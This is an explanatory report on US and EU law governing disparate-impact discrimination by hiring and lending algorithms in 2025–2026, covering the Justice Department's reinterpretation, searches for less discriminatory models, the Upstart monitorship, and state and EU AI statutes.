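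Law firms disagree about whom the opinion binds. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. The second view is closer to practice, since agencies customarily follow the office's opinions and OPM has already relied on this one. The opinion does not bind courts or protect employers from private or state lawsuits, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes. The office expressly did not address age discrimination, so its argument does not apply to the age claim against Workday.

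### The former EEOC leaders' reply

On July 1, former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal relevant to each part of the opponents' argument. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes it.

A disparity alone does not create liability, as the former officials rightly argue in defending the existing burdens of proof, which let the employer justify it. They add that Title VII has never covered only motives, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. Opponents can still argue that a disparity exposes an employer to an expensive lawsuit, and a cautious employer may act to avoid the suit itself.

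The former officials say that the Justice Department identified no evidence that disparate-impact liability pressures employers to balance their numbers by race. That goes slightly too far, since New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial distribution, as opponents fear employers will. But one city's decision about one exam is weak evidence of how often this happens, and New Haven had overestimated its legal risk.

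The former officials also deny that the two parts of Title VII conflict. They say that the *Ricci* majority reconciled them, that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and that *Callais* concerned intentional, race-based redistricting. The majority did reconcile the two parts as a matter of statute, but it expressly left the constitutional question open. The former officials are too confident if they think *Ricci* settled that question.

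The rebuttal also calls disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. Algorithms also matter to this dispute because a developer can compare many models before any of them has scored an applicant, whereas New Haven had one exam and a list of people who had already passed it.

### How a search for an alternative works

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training sample and which random numbers start the process. If a developer repeats the training with different choices, the new model may be just as accurate overall and still make different decisions about many individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

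In a basic LDA search, the developer sets a minimum accuracy and trains many models, none of which receives race as an input. For each model that is accurate enough, the developer calculates selection rates by race on data held back from training. The developer then picks the model with the smallest gap and checks it on further data not used to choose it.

This last check is essential because some models have a small measured gap by luck. Picking the smallest gap favors them, so the chosen model's gap will usually be larger on new applicants than it was in the search.

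In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied how long such a search should last. They trained 5,000 models at a time on samples of 3,000 records from public lending, employment and mortgage data. The models' largest and smallest disparities were often about 20% apart, while their best and worst accuracies usually differed by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent.

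The gains shrink because each new model is less likely to beat all the earlier ones. If a developer draws models independently from the same distribution, each of the first t + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next model beats the previous t is 1/(t + 1). After 60 models, that chance is 1 in 61, and any improvement is likely to be small. Hays and colleagues propose that a firm stop when the expected gain from another model falls below c/b, where c is the cost of training it and b is the value of reducing disparity by one unit. Their method gives an upper bound on that gain, which the firm could show to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. This answers the common objection that a search could go on forever, although someone still has to choose b. The method covers only retraining, and a firm might do better by collecting different data. Hays and colleagues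 also warn that lenders with far more data may see less variation between models.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examined whether reductions in disparity hold up on new data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on a standard income dataset, chose the version with the smallest disparity and tested it on separate records. On average, choosing from more versions reduced the disparity without making the model less useful. They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a firm with full information could efficiently find a model very close to it.

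Laufer and colleagues also warn plaintiffs and courts that someone who already has the data can nearly always build a rule that looks perfect on it, for example by memorizing who repaid. They therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform in the future, and should be suspicious of one much more complicated than the original. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that a plaintiff will struggle to build any alternative without access to the defendant's model or a good part of its training data. That is a good reason to expect firms to search for alternatives themselves, which Black and colleagues have proposed, according to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025). Opponents see the same proposal as an instruction to monitor race at every stage.

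### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search on a commercial model concerns Upstart, an online lending platform. Its model used applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges were paying more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, the firm would look for adverse impacts and for alternatives that kept the model's predictive power (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

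Upstart did not know its applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. According to Relman Colfax's second report, an applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% of being white counted as half a person in each group. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', which met the monitor's threshold for a search. The exact figure is confidential. No other group tested fell below 90%, and differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search. The monitor also found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, though it could not rule out that combinations of inputs did.

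The monitor searched for alternatives by removing different sets of variables, adjusting the training settings, and retraining the model each time. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), discusses two of the results in detail. A higher error score means less accurate predictions.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved more, to at least 90% |
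| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment correctly. The monitor doubted that, because its tests suggested that the model overestimated defaults.

The monitor considered Model 2 a viable alternative. It calculated that in roughly two-thirds of repeated tests, the existing model's average error would stay within about 10 points of its usual value. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it deployed the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range would serve the business as well. Upstart instead measured the difference between the two models' errors on the same borrowers. A batch of borrowers who are unusually hard to predict raises both models' errors,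 so one model can be consistently 4.8 points worse even though each model's error varies by about 10 points.

Upstart had the better test of whether Model 2 was less accurate. Overlapping ranges do not show that two models are equally good, and Upstart typically treated a one-point gain as enough to justify an update. But the monitor was asking whether the loss mattered in practice, and it had some evidence that the loss mattered little. Model 2 identified likely defaulters about as well as the original, so its disadvantage apparently lay in predicting early repayment, which also affects lenders' profits. In a separate experiment, an alternative model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That result is weaker than it looks, because the monitor had used later data, including data from the test period, to decide which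 variables to remove.

Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor did recommend its standard for future models, but Upstart refused, saying the standard would compromise accuracy. Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart also developed its own search method, which it said could greatly narrow approval gaps. The monitor did not validate that claim, as the parties acknowledged in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*.

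In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that firms will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it must exactly match the original's accuracy. Developers choose the original because it scores best on their preferred measure, so most alternatives will do at least slightly worse. A tolerance set in advance would be a sensible compromise, and some lenders already allow a drop of up to 5% in an accuracy measure. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard for employment cases, the company would almost certainly win a dispute like this one, because the alternative's effectiveness was debatable.

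The case partly supports the opponents' argument. Concern about disparate impact made Upstart examine its results by race, but didn't make it impose a quota or even accept a modest loss of accuracy. However, the company faced only a private agreement, not a lawsuit.

### Which kinds of debiasing are disparate treatment

Debiasing covers several practices, and the legal objection to them grows stronger as race comes closer to deciding an individual case.

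Testing a model's outcomes by race is the legally safest way to take account of race, because it changes nobody's result. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The *Ricci* majority said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of all races a fair opportunity. The practical problem is usually a lack of data on race. The European Union has addressed this with a special rule on using sensitive data to correct bias.

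Choosing one race-blind model over another because its disparity is smaller is more controversial. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that many such choices are not discrimination and need no special justification. There is seldom one correct model, so an applicant has no right to the version that would have favored them. New Haven's firefighters, by contrast, had studied for a particular exam and passed it. On this view, a firm should compare models before using them and be much more careful about discarding results people have already received.

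The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. Yet it keeps the third step of the test, at which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. An employer that adopts such an alternative to avoid liability is acting because of the disparity. If that were always unlawful, the employer could break the law by accepting the alternative or by refusing it. The office could reply that a refusal is merely evidence of a bad motive, but that does not explain how the employer may lawfully accept the alternative, so Kim's position fits the statute better.

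Using race during training is harder to classify. In adversarial debiasing, the method behind Upstart's own search, a second model analyzes disparities in the first model's results and provides feedback that reduces them. The finished model need not receive anyone's race, but race has influenced the weight it gives to everything else. Legal scholars offer different answers:

- Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts may treat many of these methods as affirmative action. They think the safest justification comes from government-contracting cases, which allow race-conscious remedies tied to specific, measured past discrimination.
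- Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution leave room for race-aware design, partly because the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers.
- Kim would ask what a particular method does, and would not presume that every use of race in building a model is disparate treatment.
- Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the law does not forbid every use of race inside an algorithm. If a trait predicts an outcome well for one group and poorly for another, a model could use race to decide how much weight the trait deserves.

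Bent, Hellman, and Ho and Xiang all wrote before the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The precedents Bent relies on remain in force, but the current Court would probably read them narrowly. Hellman's proposal is especially risky for a lender. Even Relman Colfax, which supports debiasing, says that using race as a variable in a credit model is disparate treatment, with limited exceptions. Training methods that leave race out of the finished model are more likely to survive a legal challenge, though a careful firm would still prefer to choose among race-blind models.

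Setting different cut-offs by race is the clearest violation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, also banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Congress evidently thought employers could reduce disparities without these practices, which weakens the claim that the two parts of the statute conflict.

Upstart did something close to this before the monitorship began. It grouped colleges by their graduates' average income, then adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as the rest. Two colleges whose graduates earned the same could therefore be treated differently because of their students' race. Opponents would have a stronger case against that adjustment than against Model 2, which left out some variables for everyone.

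### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules that officials adopt with race in mind. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the share of Asian American students admitted fell after the district began to take account of poverty at applicants' previous schools. A parents' group sued in 2020, alleging that the district made the change in order to reduce that share. The district now uses a lottery that it calls colorblind, but students from richer schools, where Asian Americans are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter it.

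The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit because Asian American students still received a larger share of places than their share of applicants. Under this approach, a group that makes up 30% of applicants has not suffered the necessary harm if its share of places falls from 50% to 35%, even if officials wanted the fall. In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, a libertarian criticism of the approach, Somin (2026) argues that it would permit deliberate discrimination against successful minorities. Somin's wife was one of the parents' lawyers in the earlier case on which the Fourth Circuit relied.

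The question before the Court, as Somin quotes it, is whether someone who alleges racial discrimination in an admissions policy that is neutral on its face "must establish that the targeted racial group suffered an aggregate disparate impact", measured against that group's share of the applicant pool. The case concerns how to prove intentional discrimination by a public body. It does not involve an algorithm, and the Court has not agreed to decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional.

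Applying the case to model selection is therefore an inference. If the parents win, applicants from a group that a model still favors might find it easier to sue a public employer that chose the model to narrow a racial gap. They would still have to prove that the choice was discriminatory, and the Court could rule for the parents without deciding whether wanting to reduce a disparity is enough to make a choice discriminatory. The ruling would affect private firms only if courts applied the same reasoning to Title VII or the lending and housing laws. A ruling for the county would make these suits harder to bring when the group's share of selections still matches or exceeds its share of applicants.

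## What US states and the European Union require instead or as well

Disparate-impact liability applies after the harm, when someone who has lost a job or been denied a loan sues. Some US states and the European Union also impose duties beforehand, such as testing a model for bias, documenting it or assessing its likely effects. Most of these duties depend on liability, though in theory they could replace it. Looking for disparities achieves little unless another law makes certain disparities unlawful.

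Audit requirements also achieve little if companies can ignore them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit of them. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law also lets employers decide whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered.

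### Colorado, California and New Jersey

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relied mainly on duties that applied before any harm occurred. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer with a hiring model would have had to run a risk-management program, assess the model's impact every year, and report any discrimination it discovered to the state attorney general. But the act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a court would still have needed discrimination law to decide which disparities were unlawful.

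Those duties never took effect. Colorado delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and replaced the act in May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) lists a lawsuit by the AI company xAI and pressure from President Trump as likely causes.

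The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. A company must give notice when software will materially influence a decision about a job, home, loan or other listed service. If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the software's role within 30 days and explain how to find out more, including who developed it and what kinds of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and can ask a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not require anyone to measure selection rates by race or sex.

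Colorado relies on its existing discrimination laws to address unlawful disparities, but its new act makes those laws easier to use against developers. A developer can be liable if a customer used its tool as intended and the tool materially influenced an unlawful decision. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the customer, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. Under this act, that argument would more often reduce a developer's share of the fault than remove it.

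The details depend on rules that the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) proposed in August. Under that draft, an employer would have to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the tool's adverse result. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons. A revised draft followed in October. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect, and asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

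California uses liability to encourage testing. Its Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on job discrimination, including disparate impact, covers automated decisions. The regulations don't require employers to test their software, but they make testing relevant evidence in a lawsuit, along with its quality, its results and the employer's response. An employer that never tested, or that found a disparity and ignored it, is therefore in a weaker position. Employers must also keep data from automated systems for four years, which could preserve the selection rates a plaintiff needs. This is a sensible design, but the incentive to test exists only because employers can lose disparate-impact cases.

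New Jersey has written disparate-impact liability into its regulations. The rules, effective December 15, 2025, largely codify the three-step test that the state's courts already used, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025). The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) defines automated employment decision tools to include software that only aids a human decision. State guidance summarized in Boudjalis' *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (2026) makes employers responsible for vendors' tools. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes that an employer may be liable even if it took reasonable steps that failed. That is stricter than Colorado's original duty of reasonable care, which a careful company could have met despite a bad result.

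New Jersey's rules are the closest substitute for the disappearing federal enforcement, because they rest on state law and define which disparities are unlawful. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as proxies for protected classes. New York added disparate impact to its Human Rights Law in December 2025, and DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* counts four states that have recently passed laws of this kind. In lending, the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, lists Illinois and New Jersey as moving to preserve or strengthen disparate impact, but reports that a similar effort stalled in Delaware.

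### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has applied older laws to algorithmic lending. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and, she alleged, given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

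A college's default rate is neutral on its face and may well predict repayment. In court, Earnest could have argued business necessity, and Campbell might have had to show that a model without the variable would do about as well. The settlement avoided that dispute, so it is weak evidence of what the law prohibits. Under it, Earnest agreed to test its models for fair lending, assess their risks, set up internal controls and report to the attorney general. These duties resemble the ones Colorado later repealed, except that in Massachusetts they came from a threat of liability and bind one company.

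Campbell relied on the state's consumer-protection law and on ECOA, the federal law against credit discrimination. Now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, a similar case would have to rest more heavily on state law. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance committing them to keep enforcing both kinds of law. The guidance gives applicants no new rights, and most state attorneys general did not sign it. But Smith notes that it also contains practical advice, and a lender that reads it would have difficulty claiming that a case like Earnest's was unexpected.

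### The federal attempt to displace state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. It exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so New Jersey's rules would probably have mostly survived, while Colorado's AI Act would not. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt to block state AI laws, through the annual defense bill, failed that December.

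President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which criticizes state laws for making compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and for regulating beyond state borders. It also claims that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between protected groups (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that the Colorado law did not expressly require anyone to embed ideological bias. The order is partly right, because a developer who fears liability may accept a less accurate model, as Upstart's monitor recommended. But a slightly less accurate prediction is not a false statement, and Colorado's original act covered only unlawful disparities, so a defendant in a disparate-impact case could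 still offer a justification.

An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws, but a president cannot enact a statute. An agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency that power. The existing discrimination statutes mostly preserve state law. Title VII overrides a state law only if that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids, and ECOA bars the CFPB from declaring a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. The administration's best argument under Title VII would be that state disparate-impact laws push employers into disparate treatment, which Title VII forbids, so preemption depends partly on the unsettled dispute over debiasing.

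Trump's order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, asked for a bill that would preempt those laws, and directed the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look in their own statutes for grounds to preempt them. Congress has not yet passed such a bill.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would use its power over deceptive practices against companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports the FTC's reasoning that a company deceives its customers if it advertises accuracy while quietly adjusting its model to satisfy a state law, and that federal law therefore overrides the state law. The digital-rights group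 EFF (2026) replied that the agency cannot displace laws Congress has left in place, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) called the statement an attempt to get around the legislative process. The FTC's argument also has a simpler weakness, which is that a company could usually obey both laws by telling customers it had adjusted the model.

The states also argue that protecting their residents is a core state responsibility. A bipartisan group of 24 attorneys general told the FCC that it has no authority to override their AI laws, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). Fifteen states and the District of Columbia are suing the Department of Housing and Urban Development over funding conditions that they say would make state agencies limit fair-housing protections that go further than federal law (National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing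 Enforcement* (2026)). A state that needs the money might limit its protections even if federal law doesn't preempt them.

The main lawsuit over a state AI law is xAI's case against Colorado, filed in April 2026. The company argues that the original act violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees. The Justice Department (2026) joined xAI, objecting that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department argues in its complaint that deployers would adjust their systems until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026).

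The exemption was the weakest part of Colorado's position, since it let companies discriminate on purpose if the aim was diversity. The new act drops both the exemption and the duty to prevent disparities, which removes most of the equal-protection claim. But the suit still affects the new act because the court, with both sides' agreement, barred the attorney general from enforcing either law over anything that happens up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The company need not make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November. The order's wording does not limit the pause to xAI. Because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, they will probably be unenforceable when they take effect on January 1.

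### The EU's AI Act

The European Union kept its discrimination law and added duties that apply before any discrimination has occurred. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. The list does not name tenant screening, although a score like SafeRent's might count as a credit score. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, and some on the deployer, the company that uses it.

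Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act sets no threshold like the four-fifths rule and does not specify which measure of disparity to use.

Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU data-protection law treats as sensitive and normally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process sensitive data if that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other companies, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. EU data-protection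 law does not class sex and age as sensitive data, so the exception matters most for ethnicity, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to deployers.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, and how people will oversee the system and handle complaints. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a hiring tool is exempt unless it falls into one of these groups.

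None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most private systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large firm, whichever is higher).

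### Indirect discrimination

A provider can comply fully with Article 10 and its customer can still lose a discrimination case, because a separate, older body of law defines unlawful disparity. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Similar directives cover sex discrimination in employment and services. EU law prohibits discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work, though many member states go further.

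Courts apply no fixed ratio. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this gap too small on its face, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

Under EU law, the claimant first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the burden then moves to the employer. At this stage EU law is tougher on employers than the American three-step test. A US plaintiff must find the less discriminatory alternative, whereas an EU employer has to prove that its practice was necessary, normally by showing that nothing less harmful would have worked as well. Proving necessity may not be enough. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company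 had placed meters about six meters up in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice said that even if no other measure would work as well, the national court had to consider whether the harm to residents outweighed the benefit. In theory, an accurate hiring model could fail that test but pass the American one.

EU law also treats some cases as direct discrimination, which requires no proof of intent and which employers can seldom justify. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this category covers more biased software than lawyers usually assume, including models that rely on a proxy inseparable from a protected trait. In the United States, an employer that used such a proxy unintentionally would normally face only a disparate-impact claim.

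Scholars doubt that this law and the AI Act fit together well. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue that judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disadvantage matters, so a developer cannot turn the law into a test for software. Yet Article 10 requires the developer to look for illegal discrimination before a case arises. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck and colleagues (2024) welcome the move toward the design stage but find the Act unclear about what detecting and correcting bias involves. Technical standards should fill in some of this. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, Wachter (2024) objects that industry has too much influence over those standards and that providers mostly assess themselves. Her objection is serious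 because a standard could define adequate testing in practice, even though it cannot bind a court on what counts as discrimination.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a vendor's software rejects a Black accountant's job application in early 2028. She doesn't know that the software passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Assuming the new AI laws in Colorado and the EU have taken effect as planned and cover the software, her legal position depends a good deal on whether she applied in Denver or Berlin.

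In Denver, Colorado's act would entitle her to a notice that software played a part, its developer's name on request, and perhaps a human review, but not to the two pass rates. She could file a federal charge within 300 days, but the EEOC no longer investigates charges based only on disparate impact, so she would probably have to sue. If her complaint survived a motion to dismiss, which Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday did not, she could demand the employer's records and have an expert calculate the rates.

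In Berlin she could ask for an explanation under both data-protection law and the AI Act. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a phone contract because of her credit score, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain intelligibly how it used someone's data. That explanation would cover only her own application. German employers seldom record ethnicity, so pass rates by ethnicity might not exist. *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (Hacker, 2018) considered this lack of access to data and algorithms the main obstacle for victims in Europe.

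Two older rulings would help her. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice made an employer justify an opaque pay system once women showed that they earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file of the person who got the job, but that an employer's refusal to give any information can count toward a presumption of discrimination. A German court might extend this reasoning to an employer that cannot explain its software. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand the technical documents the AI Act requires and, if those are not enough, ask for a test of the system. These steps could produce the missing pass rates, but she cannot compel the bodies to take them.

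In Denver she could sue the employer. She could also try to sue the vendor, either under Colorado law or on the theory that it acted as the employer's agent. The federal ruling against Workday on that theory does not bind Colorado courts. In Berlin her claim would be against the employer. The vendor answers to regulators under the AI Act, which gives her no claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and sue over the harm they cause, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software, but not discrimination on its own.

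If a rejected applicant won a disparate-impact case under Title VII, a court could order the employer to hire her, pay lost wages and stop using the tool. It could not award damages for distress or punitive damages, because Congress reserved those remedies for intentional discrimination. A German court could not order the employer to hire her, but it could award compensation for the discrimination itself, capped at three months' pay if she would not have got the job even without the discrimination. She would normally have only two months from the rejection to claim it.
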